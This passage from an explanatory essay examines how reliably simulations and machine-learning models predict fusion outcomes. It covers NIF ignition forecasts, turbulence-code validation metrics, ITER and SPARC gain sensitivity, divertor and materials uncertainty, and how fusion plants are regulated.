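The fourth step looks the weakest. A diagram in the slides lists four shots with seven outputs each, or 28 measurements. A bell-shaped distribution over eight inputs has 44 unknowns (8 averages, 8 variances and 28 covariances), so the data can't determine the distribution without the experts' prior beliefs. The forecast also assumes the new design would have much the same flaws as the old one.

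*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the team's model gave a probability of ignition above 70% before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74%.

The team's forecast before the shot was about 50%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the figure as 50.2% and reports that the team finished its analysis in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Eight days after the shot, the laboratory's director told reporters that the predictions had given "a better than 50% chance", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough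 experiment*. The higher figure of 74% appears to come from a revised model, because Kelli Humbird, who worked on both versions, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the prediction from 50% to 70%. The 74% is therefore best read as a hindcast, made by people who knew that the shot had worked.

The revisions also changed the probability for the 2021 design, from 17.3% in the laboratory's article to 7% in Kustowski and colleagues' slides a few months later.

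### What one success can show

On 5 December 2022 the shot produced 3.15 MJ. Ignition was only about 1.5 times as probable under a 74% forecast as under a 50% one, so the result is weak evidence for choosing between them. It is stronger evidence against the view that the new design was no better than the old, since ignition was about seven times as probable at 50% as at 7%. Twenty shots of one design would produce about 10 ignitions at 50% and about 15 at 74%, give or take 2 in each case, but NIF makes at most a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, and the designs keep changing.

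The yield forecast is more informative than a yes-or-no prediction. If the chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ was about half, the median forecast was about 2 MJ. The measured yield of 3.15 MJ fell inside the middle half of the predicted distribution, near its top. That is a good result for a blind prediction, though Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design validated the predictions. They also published forecasts for three untested designs. For one, they gave a 93% chance of ignition and a 50% range of 6.0 to 9.9 MJ, and for another, a 74% chance and a range of 1.9 to 8.6 MJ. If the team keeps issuing such forecasts before each shot, outsiders would be able to check how often the results fall within the forecast ranges, as hurricane forecasters do.

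Other teams now make forecasts too. In *Pre-shot predictions and post-shot analysis of high yield implosions*, Haines, Kritcher and colleagues use a different code and still find prediction difficult because the burning fuel amplifies small differences in the capsule. Even so, design work has gone well. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a team cut windows into the metal cylinder to let X-rays out, and the shot still ignited, producing 2.4 MJ.

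The next extrapolation is larger. NIF's record yield is 8.6 MJ, from a 2.05 MJ laser pulse. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, Brunton (2026) expects an upgrade to 2.6 MJ, due in 2032, to yield more than 30 MJ, about 3.5 times the record from a pulse 27% larger. Kustowski and colleagues' simulations suggest that yields may level off after the upgrade, so the first shots will test both the expected jump and the possible plateau.

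### Turbulence in a magnetic bottle

Most magnetic fusion machines are tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber at up to about 100 million degrees. Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, and the main task of the codes is to predict how fast. *A general framework for quantifying uncertainty at scale* estimates that one run of GENE, a widely used turbulence code, takes 10,000 to 100,000 core-hours, and the result depends on several dozen parameters. The 59-run rule would take up to 6 million core-hours. Computing Sobol indices for 30 inputs, at 1,000 samples each, would take at least 320 million.

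Analysts therefore use reduced models, which replace the full turbulence calculation with simpler formulas based on theory, experiments and earlier runs. *A simplified model to estimate nonlinear turbulent transport by linear dynamics* explains that the full codes take too much computing to follow a plasma for as long as it holds its heat, so larger programs combine reduced models instead. Errors in each formula carry into these programs' predictions.

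A coupled simulation includes a turbulence code but runs it only part of the time. *Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification and Surrogate Modelling* (2023) describes a workflow in which one code calculates the shape of the magnetic field, a second calculates how fast turbulence moves heat and particles, and a third uses those rates to update the temperature and density. Because the turbulence changes far faster than the temperature, the simulation can run the turbulence code until its average output settles, then move the temperature forward in a much longer step.

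If the turbulence code stops too early, the third code receives a wrong rate. A 2021 paper by Luk and colleagues, which Coveney and colleagues summarise, compares ways of deciding when the turbulence has settled and of bridging the two time scales. It then compares the distributions of predicted and measured values, using the Wasserstein distance and two measures of overlap, the Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

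The measures can disagree, which is a good reason to report more than one. Suppose the measured temperature is 2.5 ± 0.1 in some unit. A prediction of 2.0 ± 0.1 has a Hellinger distance of 0.98, and a prediction of 4.5 ± 0.1 has one of 1.00, the maximum. These scores are almost equal, but the Wasserstein distances, 0.5 and 2.0, show that the second prediction is four times as far off. If the uncertainties on the first prediction and on the measurement grow to ± 0.5, the Hellinger distance falls to 0.34, so larger uncertainties again improve the score.

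Such checks are not yet routine. *Duqtools* (2024) describes software meant to let fusion researchers produce confidence intervals by a standard set of rules.

### Testing many quantities at once

A turbulence code can predict the right total heat loss for the wrong reason, for instance by overestimating the loss through electrons and underestimating the loss through ions. The total is also easy to match because it is so sensitive to the temperature gradient that an analyst can often bring it into agreement by adjusting the gradient within its measurement error. *Milestone in predicting core plasma turbulence* therefore compares the turbulence code GENE with more simultaneous measurements than any earlier study, taken from the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade, and reports success. Agreement on many quantities is much less likely to be luck, but the test covered only the hot core of the plasma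 in an existing machine.

Results near the edge are worse. *Validation of edge turbulence codes against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case* (2021) compares several codes with one set of measurements from TCV, a Swiss tokamak. For each measured quantity j, the method calculates a disagreement Rⱼ between 0 and 1 and a sensitivity Sⱼ, which is near 1 for precise data and near 0 for poor data. It also gives a weight Hⱼ, which is lower for quantities that take more assumptions to derive. Two numbers then summarise the comparison:

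χ = Σ HⱼSⱼRⱼ / Σ HⱼSⱼ

Q = Σ HⱼSⱼ

Here χ runs from 0 for agreement to 1 for complete disagreement, and the quality Q increases with the number and precision of the measurements. Suppose one code has χ = 0.1 and Q = 0.4 from a comparison with two imprecise quantities, and another has χ = 0.3 and Q = 45 from a comparison with fifty precise ones. The evidence for the second code is better, though its χ is worse.

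The codes in the TCV comparison scored between 0.83 and 0.94 when the simulations were treated as having no error of their own. Giving them the same uncertainty as the measurements lowers the range only to 0.70–0.87. In a grid study, the average profiles at the plasma's outer edge stayed similar on grids of 2, 1 and 0.5 mm, but the kind of turbulence changed as the grid got finer, so checking only the averages would have wrongly suggested that the simulation had converged. *Validation of Hermes-3 turbulence simulations against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case* (2025) has since applied the same published comparison to another code, which makes it possible to track progress.

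### ITER and SPARC

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. About a fifth of the fusion power, or 100 MW, stays in the plasma and helps to heat it. The design therefore has to balance losses of 150 MW. This is what happens if the plasma keeps its planned temperature and density but holds its heat better or worse than expected:

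| Time for which the plasma holds its heat | Losses | Heating needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer | 125 MW | 25 MW | 20 |
| As designed | 150 MW | 50 MW | 10 |
| 10% shorter | 167 MW | 67 MW | 7.5 |
| 20% shorter | 188 MW | 88 MW | 5.7 |

The real drop would be steeper, because tokamaks hold heat less well as heating increases. A modest error in the turbulence calculation therefore causes a large error in the predicted gain. SPARC, from the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is a smaller tokamak with much stronger magnets. In 2020 its designers projected a gain of about 11 if the plasma holds heat as well as a formula fitted to earlier tokamaks predicts, and just over 2 if it does 30% worse. They set the machine's goal at a gain above 2, which was sensible because SPARC would still meet it in the worse case.

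Much of this uncertainty comes from the edge of the plasma. Turbulence in the core increases so sharply with the temperature gradient that the core temperature is roughly proportional to the edge temperature. If the edge is 20% cooler than predicted, the core is too, and at a fixed density the fusion power falls by about 36%. The TCV comparison does not test this directly because it covers a weaker mode of operation than ITER and SPARC need.

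Both machines must enter that stronger mode, called high confinement, which appears suddenly when the heating power passes a threshold. Physicists have known about the jump since 1982 but could not calculate the threshold reliably. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a model from the Swiss institute EPFL can. ITER will provide a severe test, but its 2024 schedule does not have it using tritium until 2039.

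### Heat and neutrons at the wall

Heat that escapes from a tokamak lands mainly on an armoured part of the wall called the divertor. ITER's divertor has to withstand about 10 MW per square metre, more than 800 times the load on the heated plate. The peak load depends most on the width of the layer that carries the heat out. A formula fitted to existing tokamaks gives a width of about 1 mm for ITER, while simulations with a turbulence code called XGC have given more than 5 mm. The same power through a layer a fifth as wide makes the peak load five times higher, if nothing else spreads it. As with the plate's rival model, the formula and the code both fit existing machines, and only a test at the new conditions can show which is right. Meanwhile, designers plan for the narrow layer by adding gases such as neon, which radiate much of the heat away before it reaches the divertor.

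Neutron damage builds up more slowly. Each deuterium–tritium reaction releases a neutron with several times the energy of a typical neutron from nuclear fission. These neutrons knock atoms in the wall out of place and create helium there, which can make steel brittle. ITER's wall should take fewer than three displacements per atom over its life, whereas a power plant's would take tens. No facility can yet expose samples to that dose of fusion neutrons. Substitute tests in fission reactors produce far less helium for the same number of displacements, and ion beams damage only a thin surface layer, much faster than a fusion reactor would.

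Gilbert, Arakawa and colleagues say in *Perspectives on multiscale modelling and experiments to accelerate materials development for fusion* that predictions of how materials will perform in a fusion reactor rely on modelling. *Development of multi-scale computational frameworks to solve fusion materials science challenges* (2024) reviews a US project that uses simulations of tungsten's atoms to build larger-scale models of the material, which researchers can check against experiments. Agreement with ion-beam tests supports the model of displaced atoms, but it is much weaker evidence for predictions about the combined effects of displacement, helium and heat over years.

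### Which decisions can rest on simulation

Designers of STEP, a prototype power plant planned in the UK, start with PROCESS, a program containing simple models of the whole plant. *Digital* explains that an optimiser can use PROCESS to find, say, the smallest machine that delivers 100 MW of electricity, and that the designers then examine promising concepts with slower, more detailed codes. This second stage is essential because an optimiser tends to pick designs whose performance the simple models overestimate.

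| Decision | What can support it now |
|---|---|
| Which capsule to fire next | Simulation, since the shot itself is the test |
| How thick to make the radiation shielding | Simulation with a safety margin, since the basic physics of neutron transport is well measured |
| How strong to make the magnets' supports | Simulation, backed by tests of the materials and components |
| How much fusion power to promise | Only a wide range, until a tokamak runs with a plasma that mostly heats itself |
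| How narrow a heat layer the divertor must survive | The pessimistic estimate, until a machine like ITER or SPARC measures it |
| How often to replace the wall | A cautious first guess and regular inspection, until test samples have taken a comparable dose |

Fusion regulators are mostly concerned with radioactive material. A fusion plant can't have a runaway chain reaction, so the main hazards are tritium and the parts that neutrons have made radioactive. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, as it does particle accelerators, and not as reactors. Under those rules, anyone licensed to hold more than 20,000 curies of tritium, about two grams, must either show that an accidental release would not give a person off site more than 10 millisieverts, or prepare an emergency plan. The UK also exempted fusion from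 nuclear site licensing in 2023, leaving it to environmental and workplace safety regulators. France, by contrast, licenses ITER as a nuclear installation.

An applicant in the United States therefore has to defend its estimates of how much tritium the plant holds and how a leak would spread, but not its predicted gain. White, Baglietto and colleagues note that the fission industry motivates much of the validation work in its field, while a fusion industry is only beginning to emerge. A plant that produces half the power its designers predicted may still be legal to run, and whoever paid for it bears the loss. The investors and governments that fund these machines would have to demand the validation evidence themselves.
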